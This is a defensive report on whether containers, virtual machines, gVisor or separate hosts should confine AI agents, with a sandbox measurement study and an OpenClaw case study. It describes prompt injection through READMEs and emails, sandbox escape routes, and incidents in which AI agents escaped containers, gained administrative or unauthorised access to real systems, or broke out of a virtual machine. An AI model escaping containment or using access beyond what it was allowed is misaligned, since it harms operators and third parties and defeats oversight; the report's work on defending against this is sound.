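# Choosing the host, virtual machine or container as the security boundary for AI agents

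## What a security boundary is, and how containers, virtual machines and hosts differ

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as running a command or editing a file, and ordinary software carries it out. An agent that runs code can do whatever the code can do, so the people who deploy one usually confine it. The three main layers they can use are the container, the virtual machine (VM) and the host. All three involve a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and processes. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of a kernel that they share with other processes. A VM is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The host is the computer, including its operating system, on which containers or VMs run. The layers stack, so whoever deploys the agent has to decide which one is the security boundary,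 the layer that must still confine everything inside it even if all of it has turned hostile.

A developer might ask a coding agent running on their laptop to fix a bug in a web application. The agent reads the repository, downloads packages, runs their installation scripts, starts a test database and repeats the tests until they pass. Strangers wrote most of the code that runs in the process, and nobody reads it first.

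An attacker can compromise an agent in several ways. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for users of its coding agent Claude Code, gives an example of prompt injection in which a repository's README file contains unusual instructions that the model may follow. A malicious package is a more direct route, because the agent runs the package's code itself. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) adds the case of agents that install malware under package names the model made up. Its design assumes that an adversary fully controls everything inside the sandbox, however that happened. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) similarly separates prompt safety, which concerns what a model decides, from execution security, which concerns what happens once that decision reaches the operating system. Execution security matters even when the model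 is well behaved, since it can still run a harmful command, and the system can refuse such a command even when the model has been hijacked.

If the hijacked agent runs as an ordinary program under the developer's account, it can reach nearly everything the developer can. Anthropic lists files that commonly hold secrets, such as cloud access keys, plain-text Git passwords, package registry logins and private keys. The agent could read these secrets, send them to any server and use them to log in elsewhere, all without exploiting a bug.

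### Which things may fall together

Microsoft's criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to patch define a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. A flaw that defeats a boundary qualifies for a security update if it is severe enough, but a way around a "defence-in-depth" feature does not qualify by itself. Microsoft's list of boundaries includes those between programs and the kernel, between users, between virtual machines, and between a device and the network. Windows Server Containers, which share a kernel, are on a separate list of things commonly mistaken for boundaries.

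A security boundary separates what an attacker gains by taking over an agent from what stays out of reach. It therefore implies a trust group, meaning the agents, users and data for which the operator accepts that a breach of one may become a breach of all. The coding agent, the application's source code and a test database of invented records could reasonably form one trust group. The developer's cloud keys belong outside it. Moving the agent from a container to a virtual machine does not protect those keys if the developer copies them into the virtual machine. The developers of gVisor, an open-source isolation system from Google, likewise note that an attacker who takes over a program inside gVisor still has whatever access the operator gave that program.

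### One request to open a file

The strength of a boundary depends on how much code handles the requests that cross it. For example, a test program that needs to open a file must go through the kernel, because programs run in a restricted processor mode and cannot access the disk themselves. The program makes a system call, passing the kernel the memory address of the file's name and a number that identifies the operation. The kernel finds the file, checks whether the program may open it, and returns a file descriptor, a number that the program uses for later reads and writes.

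Linux offers every program many such calls, and a bug in the code behind any of them may let a program take control of the kernel and so of the whole computer. gVisor's *Security Model* describes these bugs as easy to fix and as the most common form of exploit. An escape occurs when code inside a boundary gains control of something outside it.

The lightest arrangement is a restricted process. The test program stays an ordinary program, but the kernel refuses some of its requests. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) documents one Linux mechanism for this. In its example, a process may read and execute files beneath the system directory /usr, and the kernel denies all other file access that the rules cover, so a request for the developer's cloud keys fails. The rules apply to the process and all its descendants, and nobody can remove them afterwards, only add more.

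System-call filters, known on Linux as seccomp, are cruder. A filter can test the call's number and the values passed with it, but it cannot read data stored at a memory address. This request passes the address of the file's name rather than the name itself, so a filter can forbid opening files altogether but not opening a particular file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox"; filtering is meant to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach.

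The restricted process is a sound boundary only if its access rules are right and all the kernel code that the filter leaves open is free of exploitable bugs. A tight filter is hard to write for a coding agent. gVisor's developers note that a filter has to match the exact system calls a workload needs, and that a configuration general enough for most workloads exposes most of the kernel. A coding agent runs whatever compilers and test tools the project uses, so its filter has to be nearly that general.

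In a container, the same file path may lead to a different file than it does on the host, or to none. Linux containers use namespaces. *namespaces(7)*, in the Linux manual pages, defines a namespace as a wrapper around a global resource that makes the processes inside it appear to have their own isolated instance. The eight types cover resources including mount points, process numbers, network devices and user identities. When the test program asks for a file, the kernel looks up the path among the container's own mount points, so no path leads to the developer's home directory unless someone has mounted it. Containers also use control groups to limit resources such as memory and the number of processes, so a runaway test cannot use up what the rest of the machine needs.

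The host's kernel still handles the container's system calls, so the kernel's namespace code, and any other kernel code the permitted calls can reach, must be correct. Docker, the most familiar container software, blocks about 44 system calls by default and allows the rest, according to Anthropic. The container runtime, the program that sets up the container, must also be correct. Rashidi cites a flaw in the widely used runtime runc, since patched, that let a crafted container reach the host's files. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that all containers on a host depend on one kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them.

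A user-space kernel is a program that sits between the container and the host kernel. gVisor is the best-known example. Its central component, the Sentry, reimplements much of Linux in the programming language Go and runs as a normal program on the host. It intercepts every system call from the container and handles many of them itself. If the test program requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table it keeps, without involving the host kernel.

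Opening a file is more complicated, because the file is usually on the host. gVisor first used a separate helper process, the Gofer, to open files for the Sentry, but the round trips between the two were slow. gVisor (2023) describes a new default mode, in which the Gofer gives the Sentry descriptors for the container's directories and the Sentry opens files beneath them with its own calls to the host kernel. This made checking a file's details more than twice as fast. The developers acknowledged that they now rely less on system-call filters to catch bad behaviour and more on Linux's own isolation of file systems. Operators can still choose the earlier, stricter mode, which gVisor's *Filesystem* page describes as safer and slower.

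To escape through system calls, an attacker must therefore defeat both the Sentry and the small part of the host kernel that the Sentry may call. gVisor's developers stress that the two share no code, so a single bug is unlikely to compromise both. *ClawLess* (2026), which proposes a security model for agents, counts one published vulnerability in ten years for this type of system. The low count is encouraging, though it also depends on how many people have looked. The protection slows some work down. By Anthropic's figures, pure computation loses almost no speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files, such as installing packages, can run 10 to 200 times slower.

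The operating system and programs in a virtual machine are called the guest. The test program makes its system call to the guest's kernel, which looks for the file on its virtual disk. If the guest already has the data in memory, the request ends there. Otherwise, the guest kernel requests a numbered block from the disk, without passing the file's name, path or permissions outside the guest. Because the disk is simulated, the processor suspends the guest (a VM exit), and a host program called the virtual machine monitor reads the corresponding part of an ordinary file on the host.

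Two mechanisms confine the guest. Virtualisation features in modern processors pass every memory address the guest uses through a second translation table. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, controls that table, so the guest cannot address the host's memory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), whose experiments relied on this arrangement for containment, explains that all other traffic between guest and host goes through the simulated devices, and that the host treats the virtual machine as one ordinary process.

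An attacker can take full control of the guest's kernel and still be confined to the virtual machine. Confinement now depends on bug-free code in the hypervisor (on Linux usually KVM, which is part of the host kernel), the virtual machine monitor with its simulated devices, and the processor's own logic. The amount of code varies greatly. QEMU, a general-purpose virtual machine monitor, simulates USB, video and audio hardware, while Amazon Web Services' Firecracker leaves those out. The Morning Paper's *Firecracker* (2020) puts Firecracker at about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. LWN described its devices at launch as a network card, a disk and a keyboard controller with one working key, for requesting a reset. A virtual machine with so few devices, built to start fast and expose little to attackers, is called a microVM. Firecracker's microVMs start in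 under 125 milliseconds, so it is practical to give every task its own.

Virtual machines have the longer record against hostile code, because the large cloud providers use them to separate customers who have no reason to trust one another. But a virtual machine is not necessarily safer than the alternatives. gVisor's developers argue that simulated devices can be more complex than a plain system call, and that the host program behind them often runs without a sandbox. They have a product to defend, but Anthropic, which documents both options, also warns that virtual machines are not automatically more secure. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports that a tester of the model GPT 5.6-Cyber concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent skilled at hacking. A later section covers measured differences between products.

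### A separate computer

In all four arrangements, the agent runs on the same processor as the things it threatens. gVisor's developers acknowledge that any code, sandboxed or virtualised, may be able to exploit hardware side channels, which leak information through the timing and shared internals of a processor. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) reports that information can also leak between containers, and between virtual machines, through the memory in which a host caches files.

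The outermost option is to run the agent on a separate physical computer. That machine's kernel, disk and processor handle the agent's request to open a file, without involving the developer's laptop. Everything on the agent's machine belongs to its trust group. The security boundary is between the device and the network, which Microsoft defines as keeping unauthorised endpoints away from the code and data on a device. This boundary depends on the absence of bugs in whatever other machines expose to the agent's machine, such as file sharing, remote login or the office router's administration page. A spare computer provides weaker isolation if it stores the developer's usual passwords and is connected to their usual home network.

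### Towards the host, and out over the network

The danger described so far is to the host. Prasakis calls the boundary between the agent and the host the south boundary, and the boundary between the agent and every other machine the north boundary. The agent can do harm across the north boundary in two ways, by attacking outsiders or by sending out the data that its operator gave it to work on.

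A stronger kernel boundary doesn't prevent either, because neither involves an escape. Suppose the coding agent runs in a microVM with an ordinary network connection, and the project folder inside contains a database password. The hijacked agent opens the file, which it is allowed to do, and sends the contents to a server abroad. The guest kernel, the simulated network card and the hypervisor all work as designed. The remedy is egress control, which means rules on where the agent's network traffic may go, enforced outside the agent's reach. A restricted process with good egress control can protect data from theft better than a microVM with none.

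Network rules have to be specific. Landlock can restrict a process to chosen network ports but not to chosen destinations, so a rule that permits ordinary encrypted web traffic permits it to any website. A proxy, a relay that all traffic must pass through, can limit that traffic to named domains. Anthropic cautions that an agent can still send data to any domain on the list, so the list should be short.

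Two incidents from 2026, described in Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*, show the difference in practice. OpenAI's agents, running in containers with no direct route to the public internet, escaped through a flaw in an internal package server and went on to gain administrative access at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems over an internet connection that should not have been open. The container was not enough in the OpenAI case, as the article concludes, but the agents could have escaped the same way from a virtual machine with the same permitted route to the package server. The article also acknowledges that a virtual machine is not enough on its own.

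Egress rules can depend on the kernel boundary in one way. They work only while the agent cannot change them, and they often run on the host. An agent in a virtual machine would have to escape before it could change the host's firewall. The kernel boundary therefore protects the rules from tampering, but the rules still have to be well written.

### One user or many

In a single-user deployment, all the agents on a computer work for one person, with that person's data. In a multi-tenant deployment, one operator runs agents for several users or customers who have no reason to trust each other. The same escape can do very different amounts of harm in the two cases. If a company runs agents for fifty customers on one server, with each agent in a container directly on the host, one exploitable kernel bug exposes all fifty customers. If each customer has a virtual machine, with that customer's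 agents in containers inside it, the same bug exposes one customer's agents to each other. If each agent has its own virtual machine, the bug exposes nothing beyond the agent that used it.

Each step uses more resources, since every virtual machine has to start its own kernel and reserve memory. Microsoft rules out only the first design, as unsuitable for tenants who may be hostile, and gVisor's developers also advise a separate sandbox for each customer. Whether the second design is good enough depends on whether one customer's agents form a trust group. The same question arises with Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster of physical or virtual machines called nodes, because ordinary containers on one node share its kernel. If the node is itself a virtual machine, giving each agent its own virtual machine requires nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another),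 which has its own difficulties. gVisor avoids these in its default mode, which needs no virtualisation support.

A single user has less to separate, but usually has something. The laptop in the example may hold an employer's source code and a family's tax records, and its owner would not want a breach of one to expose the other.

### Packaging and isolation

Containers both isolate programs and package them. A container image bundles a program with the libraries, tools and settings it needs, so that it runs the same way on a laptop as on a server. This packaging does not depend on the container's isolation. Kata Containers, for instance, starts each container inside a lightweight virtual machine, which serves as the security boundary, and developers build and run images as before.

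This division lets a coding agent work with fewer restrictions. A container that serves as the boundary needs strict settings. Anthropic's sample configuration removes every special privilege, makes the system's files read-only, cuts off the network apart from a proxy, and stops the agent from acting as administrator. Several of these restrictions will get in the way of an agent that has to install packages and start a database. When a virtual machine is the boundary, the operator can relax the container's settings and let the agent install what it needs, because a program that breaks out of the container is still inside a virtual machine that holds only the agent's own trust group. The container still provides the right version of the database, and a clean copy if the agent breaks the current one.

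## A measurement study of five sandbox products

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) installed five sandbox products on one physical server and measured how well each isolates the code inside it from the host's kernel. Three use microVMs, each with a different virtual machine monitor: Firecracker for e2b, Cloud Hypervisor for arrakis and libkrun for microsandbox. The others are gVisor, which has a user-space kernel, and Daytona, which starts containers through runc. Andronchik and Lokhmakov distinguish a product from its engine, the component that does the isolating, because a company can ship a well-built engine with loose settings or stop updating it.

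A single product name may cover more than one kind of boundary. Daytona's *VM Sandboxes* describes an option that gives the customer a full virtual machine with its own Linux or Windows. The Daytona measurements below apply only to its containers.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume that a single operator trusts the server and runs actively hostile code on it, and that this code has no access to outside networks. They took this threat model from a classification by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They excluded attacks by one customer on another and leaks through shared parts of a processor. They did not attempt any attacks themselves. About half of their evidence comes from harmless probes of running sandboxes, and the rest from source code, security advisories and public testing records.

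### Four layers between a program and the host

The study describes every sandbox as a stack of four layers. From top to bottom, they are the untrusted program, whatever acts as its kernel, the software that mediates between the sandbox and the host, and the host's kernel. A microVM has a separate component for each layer. In gVisor, the Sentry fills both middle layers, and in a container, the host's kernel is also the program's kernel.

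When a program in a microVM requests the processor's model name, the guest kernel returns a value based on the monitor's description of the simulated hardware. In gVisor, the Sentry returns a made-up value. In a container, the host's kernel returns the real one. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 checks of this kind in each product, all within half a second so that the host's state would hardly change, and counted how often the sandbox revealed something real about the host.

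Neither e2b nor microsandbox leaked anything. arrakis leaked only the processor's name. gVisor leaked two items, the host's total memory and the product name in its firmware. Daytona leaked ten, including the kernel version and the disks' serial numbers. Such details can show an attacker which security fixes the host lacks, though they do not let the attacker out of the sandbox. A disk's serial number also identifies the machine for as long as the disk is in it.

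The study warns against reading too much into the difference between one leak and two. arrakis leaks the processor's name because of a setting the operator can change, and gVisor's developers have not yet covered the two files concerned. Daytona's ten leaks mostly result from sharing a kernel.

### Calls to the host's kernel

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also recorded which system calls reached the host's kernel while each sandbox ran a heavy workload. The three microVM products used 8, 13 and 25 different calls, gVisor used 41 and the container used 62. One would expect this order from the designs, because the guest kernels handle most system calls themselves.

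These figures describe normal use. An attacker who takes over the monitor or the Sentry can make any call that its system-call filter allows, whether or not the software normally makes it. Firecracker's filter allows 55 calls and the Sentry's allows 84. Cloud Hypervisor filters 32 of the 33 worker threads examined in arrakis. libkrun installs no filter, and in microsandbox it runs as the host's administrator, so an attacker who broke out through a bug in libkrun could use any system call to attack the host kernel.

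Daytona has no filter either, because it starts each container in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default filter and lifts most of the usual restrictions. A hostile program in the container can call the host's kernel without breaking anything first. The default filter would help somewhat, although the study found that a release from May 2026 still allows 361 calls unconditionally. The container in the study is weaker than one with Docker's default settings, and much weaker than one with the strict settings that Anthropic recommends, so its results are a poor guide to how secure a careful operator could make a container.

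The same choice limits which protections an operator can add. The study assessed whether an operator could add seven standard Linux protections, such as filters, reduced privileges and a cap on the number of processes, to each product's host-side process. With the three microVM products, the operator can add every protection that applied on the test server. The operator can add all but one with gVisor, and Daytona rules out five unless the operator edits its source code, four of them because of privileged mode. Most of these results are inferences from the code, and the study did not test whether each product still works with the added protections.

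### Fourteen risky kernel features

Another measurement tested whether a program inside each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that have figured in past attacks. The program reached 5 in gVisor, 7 in e2b, 11 each in microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in arrakis.

gVisor does best because the Sentry is an incomplete copy of Linux. Its developers never built some of the features, so a program that asks for one gets an error, whatever the host's kernel could have done. A microVM contains a real Linux kernel, which offers everything that its builder left switched on. gVisor's users pay for the protection in compatibility, since software that depends on a missing feature may not run.

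arrakis does worse than the container because its guest is so permissive. Daytona's containers have rules about which devices a program may open, and those rules block three of the 14 features. arrakis has no equivalent inside the guest, and its standard image even gives ordinary programs access to nested virtualisation. The authors confirmed with a few read-only queries that this feature was live, which means that code in the sandbox could start virtual machines of its own. They did not start one, and they could not tell whether arrakis's developers had intended to allow it.

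A program can reach 12 features in arrakis and 11 in Daytona, but this doesn't mean that arrakis isolates less well, because most of the arrakis features are in the guest's kernel, while all of Daytona's are in the host's. The main concern in arrakis is nested virtualisation. The host's hypervisor has to help carry it out, which exposes a large and complicated piece of host code to attack from the guest. An operator who does not need nested virtualisation should switch it off.

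### Published flaws and the search for them

Between May 2024 and May 2026, researchers and developers published 11 security flaws in the five engines and about 3,500 in the Linux kernel. The kernel flaws threaten the host of a container far more directly than the host of a microVM or a gVisor sandbox.

In April 2026, a security company disclosed a flaw, known as Copy Fail, that let any program become administrator on nearly every Linux system shipped since 2017. A day later, Srnka (2026) reported in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* that e2b's sandboxes were safe by design. Srnka is e2b's head of engineering and has a reason to present its product well, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov reached a similar view. They concluded that the flaw applies directly to containers, and to microVMs only through the guest kernel the operator chose.

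The engines' own records are harder to compare. All four of runc's flaws could let code out of the container, and three of them repeat a kind of mistake that runc's developers had already fixed several times. gVisor had three flaws, none of them an escape. Cloud Hypervisor had two, one of which could lead to an escape. Firecracker also had two, and the authors class both as escapes, though they had previously believed that Firecracker had none on record.

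Firecracker's two flaws look less serious in the original notices. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a security bulletin from Firecracker's developer, describes an error in the code that connects the guest to its simulated devices. An attacker with full control of the guest could crash the monitor or possibly run code on the host. But the error affects only a connection method that the operator must enable, and running code on the host requires further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel.

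INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the other flaw in *CVE-2026-1386* (2026). The attacker must be a user on the host who can already write to certain directories. The weakness is real, but someone confined to the guest can't exploit it, so it doesn't seem to count against the virtual machine as a boundary.

libkrun had no published flaws at all, and the authors refuse to give it credit for that. No program of its size is likely to be free of bugs. Either nobody has looked hard, or someone found bugs and fixed them without an announcement. libkrun has about 72,000 lines of code, not far short of Firecracker's 85,000, but it has a far smaller following among developers. Firecracker attracts more scrutiny, and it was Anthropic that reported the device flaw to AWS. A flaw that someone finds, reports and fixes adds one to Firecracker's count and leaves Firecracker safer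 than before.

To judge more directly how much scrutiny each product gets, the study looked for fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds software random or malformed input and watches for crashes, and it can run for months at little cost. gVisor's developers fuzz it continuously and show the results on a public dashboard. runc has two fuzzing tests, which cover a narrow part of its code. Cloud Hypervisor's developers have written 18, but their automatic checks compile the tests without running them. One of the 18 covers the simulated disk, where Cloud Hypervisor's escape flaw was, but an outside auditor found the flaw by reading the code by hand. The study found no fuzzer in the public code of Firecracker or libkrun.

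The authors acknowledge that this measure is limited, because Amazon probably fuzzes Firecracker in private and nobody outside can see how much. They also traced the history of five published flaws, three of them in gVisor, and could not credit a fuzzer with finding any of them. They point out that this result can understate what fuzzing finds, since a bug that a fuzzer catches early is often fixed quietly and never appears in a list of published flaws.

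libkrun has no published flaws, no public fuzzing and no independent academic study. The study describes its remaining risk as unmeasured, which seems right. An operator who picks microsandbox is trusting that the developers were careful, with little evidence either way.

### How late the fixes arrive

A fix protects operators only once it reaches the software they are running. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked separately at how soon the engine's developers release a fix and how soon the product built on that engine adopts it.

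The recorded delay in the first step is close to zero almost everywhere, partly because the developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor usually learn of a flaw in private and announce it on the day the fix is ready. The public record therefore doesn't show how long they took to fix it. gVisor's developers released the fixes for its four most recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before they published the flaws. This protected users who kept gVisor up to date, but those who stayed on an old version had no warning during that time that it was dangerous, while attackers could study the corrected code.

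The second step varies far more. By late May 2026, arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, since February 2025. In that time, Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 newer releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. The developers had released those fixes quickly, but arrakis had gone without one for 90 days and the other for a week.

The study reports a similar delay for people who run e2b on their own servers. It states that e2b's default version of Firecracker, based on release 1.14.1, had not changed for 399 days, since April 2025. That date is doubtful because INCIBE lists 1.14.1 as one of the releases that fixed a flaw published in January 2026, and the study finds that Firecracker's fixes are released on the day a flaw is announced. If both are right, e2b cannot have adopted 1.14.1 in April 2025, and the true delay was probably no more than about four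 months.

The correction does not change the more important finding. Firecracker's developers fixed the device flaw on 7 April 2026, but 44 days later e2b's default was still an earlier release without the fix. The flaw affects only operators who have switched on the optional connection method, so an unpatched installation is not necessarily exposed. Customers of e2b's own cloud service, however, cannot see which version they are using.

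Daytona, the weakest of the five on most other measures, does well here. Its standard installation uses the version of runc that comes with Docker, and that version included every fix the authors checked for. Someone who departs from Daytona's instructions and installs runc from the software archive of Ubuntu 24.04, a version of Linux, gets a copy without the fixes for three escape flaws, because Ubuntu's maintainers judged those fixes too intrusive to add to an older release.

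Daytona's good result also covers only runc. The host's kernel matters far more than runc to a container's security, given the 3,500 flaws, and no sandbox product updates it. The operator has to install kernel fixes and restart the machine. With a microVM there are two kernels to maintain, the host's and the guest's, and the guest's usually changes only when someone builds a new image.

### Why there is no overall ranking

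The authors sort the products under four headings but do not add up the results. In the table, "partly" means that a product qualifies with caveats.

| Product | Resists escape | Hides details of the host | Accepts extra protections | Passes on fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| e2b, self-hosted (Firecracker) | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
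| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Daytona containers (runc) | No | No | No | Yes |

Their reason is that the columns measure different things, and an operator can fix some of them but not others. Self-hosted e2b fails in the last column, which an operator can fix by installing a newer Firecracker, but nobody can install a separate kernel in a Daytona container. Counting the cells would also put microsandbox first, with three clear passes, which the authors specifically warn against. Its one caveat is the unmeasured risk in libkrun, and its pass for fixes means little because there have been no published flaws to fix.

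Some verdicts depend heavily on how a few flaws are classified. To pass for escape resistance, a product must have had no escape flaw in the two years and must have either continuous fuzzing or a tight filter. e2b has the tightest filter of the five, so it would have passed if neither Firecracker flaw had counted. One flaw requires an attacker already on the host, and the other requires an optional feature. gVisor's lead over e2b in the first column is therefore narrower than it looks, though gVisor's public fuzzing is still an advantage.

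Andronchik and Lokhmakov also expect that further evidence could overturn any current ranking. They plan a second stage on how each product is set up in practice, including its network rules, handling of passwords and keys, and the origin of its images. These factors could easily matter more for a coding agent than anything in the first stage. The hostile code in this study had no network access, but a real coding agent usually needs some.

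### Consequences for choosing a boundary

The study supports a fairly strong preference for a separate kernel, whether a guest's or gVisor's, over a container that uses the host's. It does not support choosing any microVM over gVisor just because it is a virtual machine. arrakis and e2b are both microVMs, but arrakis gives its guest access to nested virtualisation by default and had missed 12 releases, while e2b runs on a small monitor behind a tight filter. Before relying on either, an operator would want to know which monitor the product uses, which version, what restrictions the host places on it and which features the guest can reach. If the supplier cannot say which version it uses, the operator has to take a good deal on trust.

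Patching quickly is enough against an attacker who reuses published flaws, as someone writing a malicious package probably would, but not against one who can discover new flaws, as some AI models now can. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, published in August 2026 by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes the test whose conclusion Schneier relayed. GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in hacking, escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. The same model froze the host when run inside Firecracker but did not escape, although the tester thought it might have with more time.

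One tester ran this on one computer, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for either kind of virtual machine. The difference still fits the argument for a small monitor with few devices. The result also shows that the host's kernel adds to the risk, since a frozen host stops everyone's work even if no data gets out. In October 2026 The Hacker News reported a critical flaw in the Linux kernel that let code inside a virtual machine read the host's memory. Firecracker also depends on that kernel, and writing the monitor carefully can't fix a flaw in the kernel.

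Trail of Bits now considers a rapidly updated Linux distribution a requirement for this work. It also recommends removing features the agent does not need, monitoring the agent, limiting how long it can run and giving it a fresh environment each time. The last two measures deserve more attention than they usually get, because an agent that has ten minutes in a new microVM has much less opportunity to escape than one that keeps the same machine for a week.

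The right security boundary depends on the agent. For everyday coding work, where the likely dangers are a bad package or a hijacked session, an up-to-date microVM or gVisor sandbox is a reasonable boundary on a machine that also holds other things. If the agent is skilled at hacking, and especially if its task is to hack, the operator should assume that the virtual machine may fail. The host then belongs to the agent's trust group, so the developer's cloud keys and family records should be on another computer.

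## OpenClaw: the whole computer as the boundary for one user

A separate computer can also suit an agent with no special hacking skill if its owner wants it to have free use of the machine. OpenClaw, the best-known agent of this kind, is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own hardware and talk to through WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging app. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by the Singapore government agency IMDA, lists drafting emails, coordinating schedules and debugging code among its typical jobs. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) treats OpenClaw as representative of current agents because companies often imitate or build on open-source projects like it.

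The agent can run commands, control a web browser, and read and write files. By default, it can open any file that the person who installed it can open. Owners extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions and code. Many skills come from strangers, who publish them on ClawHub, a public registry.

### The gateway and its paired devices

The central part of an OpenClaw installation is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the host. It holds all the connections to messaging services, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. When the owner sends a message, the gateway passes it to a language model, usually one run by an outside company, along with the conversation so far and any relevant notes from earlier sessions. The model may respond with a tool call, such as running a command or opening a web page. OpenClaw runs the tool and returns the result to the model,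 which either makes another tool call or writes a reply.

The owner can pair other devices with the gateway. A paired phone can give the agent access to its camera or location, and a paired Mac can let it run commands. OpenClaw's documentation calls these devices nodes, which are unrelated to Kubernetes nodes. The owner has to approve each new device, which then receives a token for later connections. Once approved, the device is in the same trust group as the gateway, so a hijacked agent can use whatever the device makes available.

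### One trust group per gateway

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allows one trust group per gateway, either one person or a team whose members trust each other. The developers prefer each group to have its own operating-system user, computer or rented server. They assume the owner trusts the agent with that environment, so commands run on the host without approval by default. An owner can turn on approvals, but the developers describe them as guardrails and recommend sandboxing and separate hosts to anyone who needs a strong boundary.

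Very little separates the users of one gateway. Each conversation has a session identifier, which determines which history the gateway loads but does not control access. By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read every session on the gateway, including other people's. Anyone allowed to message an agent can also direct all of its tools. If five colleagues share an agent that can open the finance department's mailbox, all five can in effect open that mailbox.

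People who don't trust each other need separate gateways. For companies that host OpenClaw for several customers, OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes an experimental tool, Fleet, that gives each customer a complete gateway in its own container, with its own storage and credentials. The developers suggest gVisor, Kata Containers or microVMs for riskier work, and separate virtual or physical machines for hostile customers. Fleet does not restrict outgoing traffic, so the operator has to. Customers must also trust the host's administrator, who can read all their data.

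### Which weaknesses count as vulnerabilities

The trust model also determines which bug reports the developers accept. A report has to show that someone crossed a boundary the developers promise to maintain. Prompt injection alone does not qualify, but it does if the injected instructions also get past an access rule or a sandbox. The developers also reject reports that one user of a shared gateway can read another's conversations, or that commands run without approval. Microsoft's rules for Windows flaws are similar.

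The developers needed a rule like this to cope with the number of reports. In a post on the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger counts 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, of which the project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Reports labelled critical were the least reliable, with 95 of 109 closed. Some complained only that the agent could run commands, which it is built to do. An independent scan described in *Auditable Agents* (2026) partly supports this account. The scanner produced 680 findings and classed 615 as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its plugins wide privileges. This shows that the software largely behaves as designed, but the design may still be unsafe for a particular owner.

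The 535 published reports are still a lot for less than four months. TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* describes one case, in which a malicious website could take over the gateway on a visitor's computer. The flaw met the developers' own definition of a vulnerability because it gave a stranger the owner's authority, and they patched it within 24 hours. Trail of Bits later audited the code and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The developers have fixed all those that required action. But an owner should expect the gateway to have more flaws and want a boundary around it that holds when the gateway fails.

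*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues in which users and developers discussed OpenClaw's security. It concluded that the problems were recurring failures at trust boundaries rather than isolated bugs. In one example, a user asks the agent to debug a project, and the agent reads a configuration file and repeats the passwords in it. The researchers did not check whether each reported weakness was exploitable, so their counts are not counts of vulnerabilities. A user whose passwords leak this way is still harmed, whether or not the project would accept a bug report about it.

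Steinberger objects most strongly to *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says the researchers gave the agents administrator rights and broad command access, disabled the guardrails, used no sandbox, and then presented the results as what ordinary users get. The complaint is partly fair, because OpenClaw's developers don't support sharing an agent with hostile people, and a new user doesn't start with the guardrails disabled. But OpenClaw's documented defaults include no sandbox and require no approval for commands.

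IMDA calls OpenClaw's defaults permissive, while OpenClaw's *Security* page calls them conservative. Each description fits different settings. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from its own host, and most messaging channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent. The defaults therefore restrict who may instruct the agent but place few limits on what it may do afterwards. A malicious email gets around the restrictions on who may instruct the agent because the owner asks the agent to read it.

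### Whether to divide the agent

Using the whole computer as the security boundary makes sense if one person owns everything the agent can reach. Suppose the owner puts the agent's email tool in one container and its command line in another. An attacker who hijacks the model can use either tool through it, so separating them protects little, and escaping from the email container would gain the attacker almost nothing.

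*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) nevertheless recommends separate controls for files, browser sessions, commands, plugins and outgoing messages, with risky combinations blocked by default. IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles instead of one powerful agent. The best argument for such division is that it can break up the "lethal trifecta", which Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* describes as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent that reads untrusted web pages but has no access to the mailbox cannot leak email. Division is therefore useful when each part has different data or credentials, but much less so when the same model controls every part with the same access. Narrow agents on one gateway also need stricter session settings, or the agent that reads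 web pages may be able to read the email agent's transcripts.

OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes an optional sandbox that keeps the gateway on the host but runs commands and file operations elsewhere, by default in a Docker container. The container has no network access, no special privileges and a workspace separate from the owner's files. The developers say the sandbox is not a perfect boundary but limits the damage when the model does something foolish. It is off unless the owner turns it on, and the newer settings reference, OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing*, still lists it as off.

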